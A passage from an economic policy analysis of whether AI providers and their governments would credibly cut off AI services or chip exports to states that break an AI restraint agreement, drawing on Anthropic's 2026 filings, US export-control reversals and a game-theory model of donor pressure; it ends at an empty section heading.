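A company that loses a customer normally saves the cost of serving it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for training new models, so the cost of serving customers must have been lower. Even if it were the full 48 per cent, losing $100 of sales would not save $48, because Anthropic has promised to pay for most of its machines whether it uses them or not. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports commitments of at least $518 billion over about ten years, of which it owes roughly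 80 per cent regardless of use. (By late October the total was nearer $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.)

If the same 80 per cent applies to the machines that serve a particular state, the company saves only about $10 of the $48. It is then about $90 worse off for every $100 of fees it gives up, unless it finds another use for the machines.

### When somebody else wants the capacity

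A firm that cuts off a state may find it easy to put the freed computing capacity to another use. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and Franzen notes that the company has at times wanted more compute than cloud companies would supply. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that a firm in that position has to limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive machines. A firm that is already delaying customers can give the state's capacity to the next customer in the queue.

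In the running example, a firm that resold three quarters of the freed capacity at the old price would lose 1 instead of 4. If it resold everything at a slightly higher price, it would gain by revoking, and the threat would be credible even if the firm had no reputation to protect.

Companies sell computing power even to rivals. Elon Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic but also rents machines to it, for a reported $1.25 billion a month according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. But Almazora reports that most of the xAI deals can end with 90 days' notice, so a seller of spare capacity cannot count on such income lasting for years.

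When service is scarce, a firm that earns 4 from the state could earn 5 from another buyer, so it would prefer to drop the state even if the state had kept its word. This makes the threat to cut off a defecting state credible, but the firm can no longer credibly promise to keep serving a state that complies, as happened when the fee became a grant. A contract could fix this by making the firm pay more than 1 for withdrawing service from a state that has complied, and nothing for withdrawing it from one that has defected.

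The shortage of computing capacity may also end once the agreement takes effect. AI companies use a large part of their machines to train new models, so a treaty that capped training runs would free many of those machines for other uses, and every provider would be trying to sell the spare capacity at once. Demand for running existing models might absorb it, but a treaty's design shouldn't depend on capacity staying as scarce as it was in 2026. A firm that cuts off a large customer, and suddenly has to resell a tenth of its capacity, will probably also have to lower its price.

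#### Products made for one market

Nvidia's H20 chip shows how much a supplier can lose when goods meant for one market do not suit other buyers. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export it, and the following month Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

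Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the next quarter, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the charge. Its total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion because other customers wanted its other chips. The company could absorb the loss, but it recovered very little of the money it had tied up in stock for China.

If an AI firm cuts off a ministry's API access, the servers that handled the ministry's requests can serve a bank in another country a minute later, provided they are at a site the firm controls.

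### Data centres in the recipient's territory

Some states want the machines that run the service inside their borders, for faster service or to keep their data under their own laws. If the firm agrees and later revokes the service, the state might seize the building, cut off its power or refuse entry to the firm's staff. Even if the state does none of this, local rules may prevent the firm from using the machines for other customers.

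The Gulf has some of the largest projects of this kind. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would have spent just over $7.3 billion in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and the end of 2025, including more than $4.6 billion on data centres and $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, an Emirati AI company. It planned to spend another $7.9 billion by the end of 2029. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a different arrangement, in which G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

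The firm's loss depends partly on who owns the machines. If the firm owns them, a cutoff puts its future earnings from them at risk. If a local company owns them, the firm has less to lose, but the state keeps a large stock of AI chips, which it needs for a frontier project of its own. If the firm still has remote access, it can delete its models from the site before the cutoff. If it doesn't delete them in time, it could also lose the model weights to the state.

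A cutoff costs the firm more here when machines are hard to replace. The firm can then easily resell the machines it controls, but it also loses more from each one it leaves behind.

### Investors who are also customers

A state may be a current or prospective investor in the firm. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company and make their requests harder to refuse. He proposed to see how much the company could raise without agreeing to anything in return, and to refuse if the states asked for concessions. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic that September.

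Money that the firm has already received gives an investor little leverage over it. The investor can sell its shares, which may lower the price, but the cash stays in the company. A cutoff endangers the next investment, but losing that investment costs the firm less than the sum involved, because the firm would have given up shares in return. If another investor will pay 2 per cent less for the same shares, losing a planned $2 billion investment costs the firm $40 million.

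The more a firm needs cash, the more it matters if it offends a sovereign fund. Anthropic had $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to Almazora, and $131.7 billion six months later, according to Rijo. A company with that much in the bank can risk offending one, but a smaller company that needs to raise money by spring cannot.

### Customers elsewhere

This is the hardest item to estimate. Customers can leave Anthropic quickly. Franzen notes that usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Almazora adds that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract.

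The worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 offers a rough test of how much business a firm loses when it suspends service. Customers had reason to worry, because the company warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing by 144 per cent in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that had fallen behind their rivals, rules about keeping users' data, and perhaps the season. Some customers may also have left because of the suspension, but too few to stop revenue from growing. A firm in a slower-growing market would have less new business to offset such losses.

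### One state worked through

Suppose a firm of roughly Anthropic's size earns $1 billion a year from one state, about a tenth of its foreign sales. The state defects, and the firm considers revoking its access. The assumptions are:

- Serving the state takes compute worth 48 per cent of the fees, and the firm must pay for 80 per cent of it anyway.
- When capacity is scarce, the firm resells 90 per cent of whatever it controls at the old price. When capacity is plentiful, it resells none.
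- The state wins $50 million in contract penalties, and replacing its planned investment costs $40 million.
- One per cent of the firm's other foreign customers leave, taking $100 million a year in fees.

The last column adds a data centre in the state. It supplies half of the state's service and serves neighbouring countries that pay $300 million a year. The firm can no longer use it after the cutoff.

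| First-year cost, $ million | Scarce capacity, all abroad | Plentiful capacity, all abroad | Scarce capacity, half in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees lost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs saved | −96 | −96 | −96 |
| Earned from freed capacity | −814 | 0 | −407 |
| Neighbouring customers lost | 0 | 0 | 271 |
| Contract penalties | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Replacing the investment | 40 | 40 | 40 |
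| Other customers who leave | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| **Revocation cost** | **189** | **1,084** | **867** |

Cutting off the same state costs the firm more than five times as much when spare machines have no buyers. Putting half the capacity in the state's territory raises the cost almost as much. From the second year, the penalties and the investment no longer count, and the three totals fall to about 99, 994 and 777.

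Losing customers matters little when the firm can replace them. But when capacity is plentiful, losing 10 per cent of its other foreign customers would cost the firm about 900, nearly as much as losing the state's own business. The firm would then have good reason to care how others saw the cutoff.

Even the highest of these totals is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash. But the cutoff would cost more than the $974 million operating profit that Rijo reports for the second quarter of 2026, the only profitable quarter Anthropic disclosed. Executives who answer to shareholders every three months may give the lost profit more weight than the cash balance.

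On the scale of the running example, where fees after operating costs are 4, the three totals are about 0.8, 4.8 and 3.8.

### Why the firm gains so little from restraint

The running example's value of 6 for a year of restraint is plausible for a government that fears a rival's AI project. A company benefits from the same safety, but so do its competitors, their customers and everyone else, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and each beneficiary usually pays for too little of it.

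Suppose the firm gets only a twentieth of the value, or 0.3 a year. Revoking could still be worthwhile by deterring later states, as in the account of reputation, but the firm would have to be far more patient. Its discount factor from one decision to the next must exceed the revocation cost divided by the sum of that cost and the value of another state's restraint.

| Who decides | Revocation cost | Value of restraint | Discount factor needed |
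|---|---|---|---|
| Provider in the running example | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Firm with plentiful capacity | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Firm with scarce capacity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Government that loses a fifth of the 4 in tax | 0.8 | 6 | 0.12 |

Most of the gap between firms and governments comes from how the benefits and costs of a cutoff are divided. The firm bears most of the cost, while the government that regulates it gets most of the benefit. The firm may also expect a rival supplier to take over the business, in which case it would lose the fees without restraining the state.

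Anthropic applies the same logic to slowing its own work. In September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to slow the release of new capabilities, and Almazora points out that the company launched a new model that same month. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone and that most of the plan has to apply across the industry. A company with this view of slowing down could easily take the same view of cutting off a state, and wait until its competitors agreed to do the same.

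The firm does benefit from restraint in one way, because a state without a frontier model has to keep buying access to one, while a defector that succeeds will stop paying and may start selling its own. The fees that the firm keeps by serving a defector could therefore last only a few years. The defector may also succeed sooner by training its own model on the service's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products, according to Zhou. If serving the state for another year brought in 4 but cost the firm 5 in later sales, the firm would revoke access out of self-interest. It has the most reason to do so when the state has good engineers. A defector that is unlikely to succeed remains a customer for longer, so the firm has less reason to cut it off.

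### Legal liability

The law can make continued service expensive. Governments can fine a company for serving a state under sanctions, and victims may sue if a defector uses the company's model to do harm. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 40 would cancel out the 4 in fees. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology, or even seeming to fail, could lead to regulatory action and lost business.

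But the customer can also sue, as Microsoft found in July 2025. Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, within days of the European Union imposing sanctions on it. Nayara went to the High Court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, before the court had ruled.

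The fees can hardly have mattered to a company of Microsoft's size. Its contract with an Indian customer conflicted with European sanctions law, and the customer took it to court. If a state defected from an AI agreement, its courts could likewise order the firm to restore service that the agreement required it to withdraw. To guard against this, the service contracts would have to name defection as a ground for suspension.

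### Staff and public opinion

Employees may also leave if a firm keeps serving a defector, which would especially hurt AI firms because their employees are expensive and hard to replace. Based on the figures in its filing, Anthropic spent close to $600,000 per employee in the first half of 2026. If even a few dozen senior researchers left, the firm could lose more than a small state pays in fees.

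By August 2025, Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. That month, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was keeping a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Seven weeks after the report, Smith announced that the review had found evidence for parts of it and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the company did not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

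Microsoft gave no figure for lost revenue, and it kept the rest of its Israeli business, including its cybersecurity work. The unit also kept its archive. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

Both the staff and the newspapers were reacting to recordings of private phone calls, which anybody can understand. When a state exceeds a limit on training compute, there are no visible victims, and its hospitals may be using the service the firm would cut off. The public could easily oppose the cutoff.

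### A firm's own commitments

A firm may also revoke access because it said it would, or because its leaders would rather lose the money than keep serving the state. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

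These rules would help directors defend an unprofitable cutoff but don't require them to make one. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. A recipient would therefore have to judge the resolve of a few people, and do so again when those people left.

Anthropic kept to its terms when a powerful customer objected. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company until a federal judge blocked the move. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the following quarter, so it could afford the dispute, though nobody could have been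 sure of that when it began.

#### The limits on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's decision of September 2025 is the closest a leading AI firm has come to cutting off a whole state by its own choice. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already unable to use its commercial services. Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from such places, wherever it operated. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

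The company acted both for security reasons and to protect itself. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was also concerned that these companies could use distillation to speed up their own AI development. Amodei had also publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

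Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That is too broad, given the earlier exclusions. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) makes the narrower claim that no major American AI firm had publicly barred customers because of who owned them before.

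TRT World put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $300 million would have been about 6.5 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was serious for a company still losing money. But Anthropic earned more than 50 times that amount in the first half of 2026. With demand growing that fast, other customers would probably soon use the capacity it had freed.

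So a firm will sometimes give up a noticeable share of its sales for security reasons. Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence that a firm would punish a broken promise, because the Chinese-owned companies had made no promise about frontier AI and could not regain access by changing their behavior. Anthropic also had strong views about China before it acted, and it might not feel the same about a friendly state that broke a promise.

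The ban did not keep everyone out. Anthropic had extended its rules because Chinese companies were getting around the old ones through foreign subsidiaries. In the same month, Zhou reports, it concluded that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had manipulated its coding tool in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. In its prospectus a year later, Anthropic still acknowledged that outsiders had circumvented its controls. When a customer returns through a subsidiary or a reseller, the firm recovers part of its fees and the customer recovers part of its service. Such evasion therefore makes a cutoff less costly for the firm and less effective at deterring defection.

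## How firms, recipients and governments press each other over a cutoff

Anthropic itself decided to exclude Chinese-owned companies. Under an international agreement, a government would more likely make the decision, while a company would lose the sales. The company would then have an incentive to press its government to keep the service running, and the recipient could increase that incentive. Villanger (2003), in *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement*, shows how such pressure can defeat an otherwise credible threat.

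### A donor, a recipient and a road builder

Villanger's model has a donor, a recipient government and a large company that does business in both countries. The donor offers aid in return for economic reforms. The recipient dislikes the reforms, which would hurt groups it depends on, but would accept them to get the aid. The recipient also wants a road, which the company would build. The company is about to start a new activity, which both it and the donor would like to locate in the donor's country.

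They act in this order:

1. The recipient carries out the reforms or refuses.
2. The donor gives the aid or withholds it.
3. The company puts its new activity in the donor's country or somewhere else abroad.
4. The recipient buys the road or doesn't.

The recipient most wants the road and the aid without the reforms. Its second choice is all three, and its third is the road alone. The company wants both the road contract and a site in the donor's country, but it would give up the site to keep the contract. The donor thinks aid is wasted without reforms, so it would rather withhold aid from a recipient that refuses them, but it would rather waste the aid than lose the company's new activity.

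If each pair deals separately, conditionality works. The donor considers only the reforms and pays only if the recipient carries them out, so the recipient does. The company stays in the donor's country and builds the road. The Samaritan's dilemma doesn't arise, because this donor doesn't want to help a recipient that refuses to reform.

The recipient could try to change this by refusing the reforms and telling the company that it will get the contract only if it goes abroad whenever the donor withholds aid. If they play only once, this fails, because the company has already chosen its site by the time the recipient decides about the road, and the recipient wants the road anyway. The company expects to get the contract whatever it does, so it stays. Like the provider's threat in the running example, the recipient's threat fails because carrying it out would hurt the party that made it.

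### How a better contract makes the pressure credible

Villanger then lets the three meet every year and makes two changes. The company now decides each year where to pay part of its taxes, and the recipient can offer more than the ordinary price for the road. The following pattern can then be a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

- In a normal year, the recipient refuses the reforms, the donor pays anyway, the company pays its taxes in the donor's country, and the recipient pays the higher price.
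- If the donor withholds the aid, the company moves its taxes abroad for one year and still gets the higher price. The next year is normal again.
- If the company fails to punish the donor, or the recipient pays only the ordinary price, the arrangement ends for good. From then on the recipient carries out the reforms, the donor pays, and the company gets the ordinary price.

Four conditions have to hold. First, the donor must prefer giving aid without reforms to withholding it and losing the taxes.

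Second, the company must gain enough from the higher price to justify the cost of moving its taxes. The condition is *b*/(1 − *d*) > *K*, where *b* is the yearly difference between the two prices, *d* is the company's discount factor, and *K* is the cost of moving for a year. A patient company will accept a large loss this year to protect a small yearly bonus.

The other two conditions concern the recipient, which could save money by dropping the bonus and paying only the ordinary price. It must prefer to keep paying the bonus both in a normal year and in a year when the donor has withheld the aid and the company has done its part. If the bonus always costs the recipient *x*, and keeping the aid without making the reforms is worth *G* a year, both conditions become *x* < *dG*, where *d* is now the recipient's discount factor.

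In this equilibrium the donor pays every year for reforms that never happen, and would have been better off never offering aid. Villanger therefore finds it unsurprising that aid fell during the 1990s, though the end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause.

### Ghana in 1992

Villanger's main illustration comes from Ravi Kanbur's time representing the World Bank in Ghana. In 1992 the government had not met the conditions of a loan, and the Bank had to decide whether to release the next instalment. Kanbur recalls "a steady stream of private sector representatives, domestic and foreign", who urged the Bank to pay. Some feared the economy would suffer if it didn't, and some had government contracts and expected late payment. Other projects were slowing down because the government could not contribute its share, and many agreements tied donors' money to that share. The Bank released the instalment.

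Kanbur faced this pressure himself, so the account is good evidence that companies lobbied the lender. It does not show that Ghana prompted them to, because a government that had run out of money would have missed the same payments. Villanger concedes that outsiders can hardly tell deliberate nonpayment from a lack of money. A government can therefore delay paying the companies with the most influence over the lender and say that it has no cash.

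A second case, from private banking, shows more clearly why a lender might listen. An American loan officer named Gwynne handled a request for $10 million from a Philippine construction company whose debts were seven times its equity. The company planned to buy equipment from an American manufacturer, a longtime client that kept large deposits and pension funds with the bank. An executive of the manufacturer called to stress how much the sale mattered. Ten minutes later the bank's president called and pressed Gwynne to send the loan to the committee whether or not the borrower could repay it.

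### An AI firm in the middle

An AI agreement could have the same three parties: a state that has promised restraint, a firm that sells it chips or model access, and the firm's home government, which can forbid the sale.

Suppose the provider in the running example consists of a firm and its government. The firm collects the 4 in fees, and the government gets the 6 from restraint. The government also gains 1 in tax when the firm serves a state that keeps its promise, but loses 2 on balance when the firm serves a defector, because the service might help the forbidden project.

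If the government thinks only about the state, its threat and its promise are both credible. If the state defects, the government gets 0 by revoking the service and −2 by letting it continue. If the state shows restraint, the government gets 7 by letting the service continue and 6 by revoking it. The state can see this, so it shows restraint.

Now suppose the firm can move part of its business abroad for a year, which would cost the firm 8 and the government 5. The state defects and offers the firm an extra 1 in every year of service, provided the firm moves this business whenever the government cuts the state off. If the firm doesn't, the state will go back to restraint and the ordinary price. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 a year from next year onward is worth 9 today, so the firm would accept the loss of 8. The government now gets −5 if it revokes and −2 if it does nothing,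 so it doesn't revoke.

| Yearly payoffs | State | Firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint and gets service | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| State defects, firm protects its service | 14 | 5 | −2 |
| State defects, no service on offer | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The state can easily afford this. With the same discount factor, it would be willing to pay a bonus of up to 4.5 a year.

The state may not have to pay the AI firm a premium to win its support. Villanger's road builder keeps its contract when the donor withholds aid, so the recipient has to give it a reason to care. The AI firm already has a reason, because a cutoff ends its own sales. If the state will never return to restraint, the firm stands to lose 4 a year, which has a present value of 36 counting from next year. It would then accept a loss of 8 to get the service restored, even at the ordinary price.

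Villanger's model gives the donor no way to punish the company, so it probably understates governments' ability to resist pressure from firms. In the example, a fine of more than 1 for moving the business would raise the firm's cost above 9, and the state's plan would fail. The home government may also control export licences for the chips the firm would need abroad. Few firms are important enough that a large government would change its policy to keep them.

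### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, over the company's objections. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The order to suspend foreign nationals' access arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

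The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving access to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Refusal might have meant criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

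Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern, and said it believed the government had misunderstood a report about Fable 5's safeguards. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

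Anthropic complied the same day. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

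By then Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

#### What the order cost

No public figure exists for Anthropic's loss, but its revenue sets an upper limit. The growth rates in its filing imply sales of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or nearly $130 million a day. Losing every sale for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion. The real loss must have been far smaller, since customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to the older models. DW reported at the time that the order might set back the company's plan to go public. Anthropic applied to list its shares four months later.

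The cutoff also harmed foreign governments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber defences and left them unsure what would happen next. The partial release on 26 June went to American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. Allies that used the model to protect their networks thus learned that American companies would regain access before them, which may have damaged trust as much as the shutdown itself.

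#### How far it resembles a cutoff for defection

The order shows that a government can compel a costly cutoff within hours, without a vote or agreement from other countries. S&P Global (2026) reports that Commerce Department export-control head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that no rule required them to. When one department can act alone, a firm or a friendly state has less time to organise opposition.

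The order's legal basis is less secure. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that several accounts described the order as the first export control on particular AI models. The Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and gets an answer. If a court decided it doesn't, the government would need a new law to order the same kind of cutoff again.

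The order is much weaker evidence that a government would punish a state for breaking a promise. No state had defected, so none could regain access by returning to restraint. The models were also available again in less than three weeks. In the running example, the recipient would lose about 0.5 from 18 days without the service, a tenth of what it gains by defecting for a year.

The cutoff ended after the company negotiated with its government and offered concessions, while the foreign customers waited. That was reasonable here because the dispute was about the company's safeguards, but it would be a problem in an AI agreement. If a government cut off a defecting state and the firm could end the cutoff by offering the government research help or early access to new models, the state would get its service back without giving anything up.

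The order was also much broader than a penalty against one state should be. If a firm can't tell who its customers are, it may have to choose between serving a defector and shutting off everybody. If it sold to governments through separate, verified accounts, it could cut off only the defecting state, though people there could still try to buy access through intermediaries.

### Reversals on chip sales to China

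Chip exports give a longer record of what happens when companies push back. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Since January 2025 its policy has changed direction twice:

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
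| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, then takes 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries | Tighter |

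Companies and foreign governments pressed for looser rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the government gave up on the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry, partners and allies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang publicly argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

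It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. Trump announced after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, that he would allow H200 sales, so diplomacy may have mattered as much. But the case fits the point that a chip or AI firm needs no special reward to take a recipient's side. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so China didn't have to offer it better terms to get it to lobby Washington.

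China also weakened American leverage by limiting its own purchases. The US government approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting Beijing's approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

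These limits hurt Chinese companies, which are short of computing power. But a cutoff would do less harm to a recipient that has learned to manage with less.

### When the government takes a share of the sales

A government that collects part of the revenue has its own reason to let sales continue. Under the August 2025 arrangement, the US government was to receive 15 per cent of the revenue from sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip. For the H200, which is made in Taiwan, the government required the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China so that it could charge a 25 per cent import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this requirement.

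In the three-party example, serving a defector costs the government 2. If the government also received a share of sales worth more than 2, it would keep the service running without pressure from the firm.

A revenue share also moves the cost of a cutoff from the firm to the government. Suppose the 4 in fees is what remains from sales of 8 after running costs of 4. If the government taxes a fifth of the firm's profit, a cutoff costs the government 0.8 and the firm 3.2. A charge of 25 per cent on sales would bring the government 2 more before tax. If prices stay the same, the result is as follows, with restraint by the next state again worth 6 to the government:

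| What the government collects | Firm's loss from a cutoff | Government's loss from a cutoff | Discount factor at which the government would revoke to deter the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of profit | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| The same, plus 25% of sales | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.29 |

The firm now has half as much reason to oppose a cutoff, but the government, which makes the decision, would lose three times as much from one. Villanger suggests that a donor and a company could resist a recipient's pressure by taking a joint position, as long as that position gives little weight to the company's interests. A revenue share aligns the two in the wrong way, because it makes the government care more about the company's sales.

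The amounts have been small so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25 per cent charge on all of that would be $600 million, while the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. The money alone should hardly affect a decision about national security. It may matter more to officials who have presented the arrangement as a success, and would matter more to a small country whose largest exporter was an AI firm.

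The government also collects the charge on each shipment, so it loses future income whenever it stops sales. A single upfront licence fee would not have this effect, because the government would keep it after a cutoff.

### Where chip policy stands in late 2026

Nvidia faced pressure from the other side in November 2026. Early that month, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Huang resigned the following week. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

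Kress gave no reason. The government had not withdrawn permission, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. A Chinese analyst quoted in Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026) thinks this could lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law requires.

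Nvidia lost little by stopping. The licensed sales made up only about 2 per cent of its revenue that quarter, and Beijing was holding back most of the chips anyway. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a firm would give up a large and growing market under the same pressure.

The government's new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Without this rule, a Chinese company that could not import chips could rent the same chips in another country.

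Commerce issued the rule, but according to its export-control office (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. In June, by contrast, Commerce had acted against Anthropic without review by other agencies. A recipient trying to predict a cutoff would therefore need to know which part of the government was in charge at the time.

The main changes that Morrison Foerster list keep the case-by-case review of direct H200 sales. So the government tightened access to rented chips, which brought in no tariff, but left open direct sales, on which it collects 25 per cent. Revenue may explain this choice, but the government might also have wanted to keep its understanding with Xi, or have seen no need to ban sales that had already stopped.

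China had not promised restraint in return for any of these chips, so the changes in policy were not responses to its keeping or breaking such a promise. A state considering an AI agreement would learn from this record that it could lose access to American chips, but not that good conduct would preserve that access.

The new rule also affects countries that are not its main target. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that the chips would be diverted. It makes an exception for qualifying buyers whose parent company is American, so an American cloud firm in Malaysia can receive chips that a Malaysian competitor needs a licence to buy.

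## When the defecting state is an ally or partner

A provider often wants more from a recipient than fees and restraint. It may need an air base, a vote in an international body, investment, or help against a rival. A recipient that loses the service can withhold these in return, so revoking the service puts other cooperation at risk.

Suppose the recipient in the running example also lets the provider use an air base, which is worth 8 a year to the provider, and would close it if the provider revoked the service. The table shows what the provider gets after a defection, both when it earns 4 in fees and when it pays 4 to supply the service as a grant.

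| Provider's payoff after a defection | Continues | Revokes, no base at stake | Revokes and loses the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| It earns 4 in fees | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| It pays 4 as a grant | −4 | 0 | −8 |

With fees, the base raises the revocation cost from 4 to 12, so a provider that might revoke to deter later states needs a discount factor above 0.67 instead of 0.4. With a grant, the provider would normally be glad to stop paying a defector, but here it keeps paying because it would rather lose 4 on the grant than 8 on the base.

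The recipient may be bluffing, since it could lose rent or protection by closing the base. If the provider thinks closure is less than 50% likely, its expected loss is below 4 and it still stops the grant.

### Pakistan, 1979 to 1990

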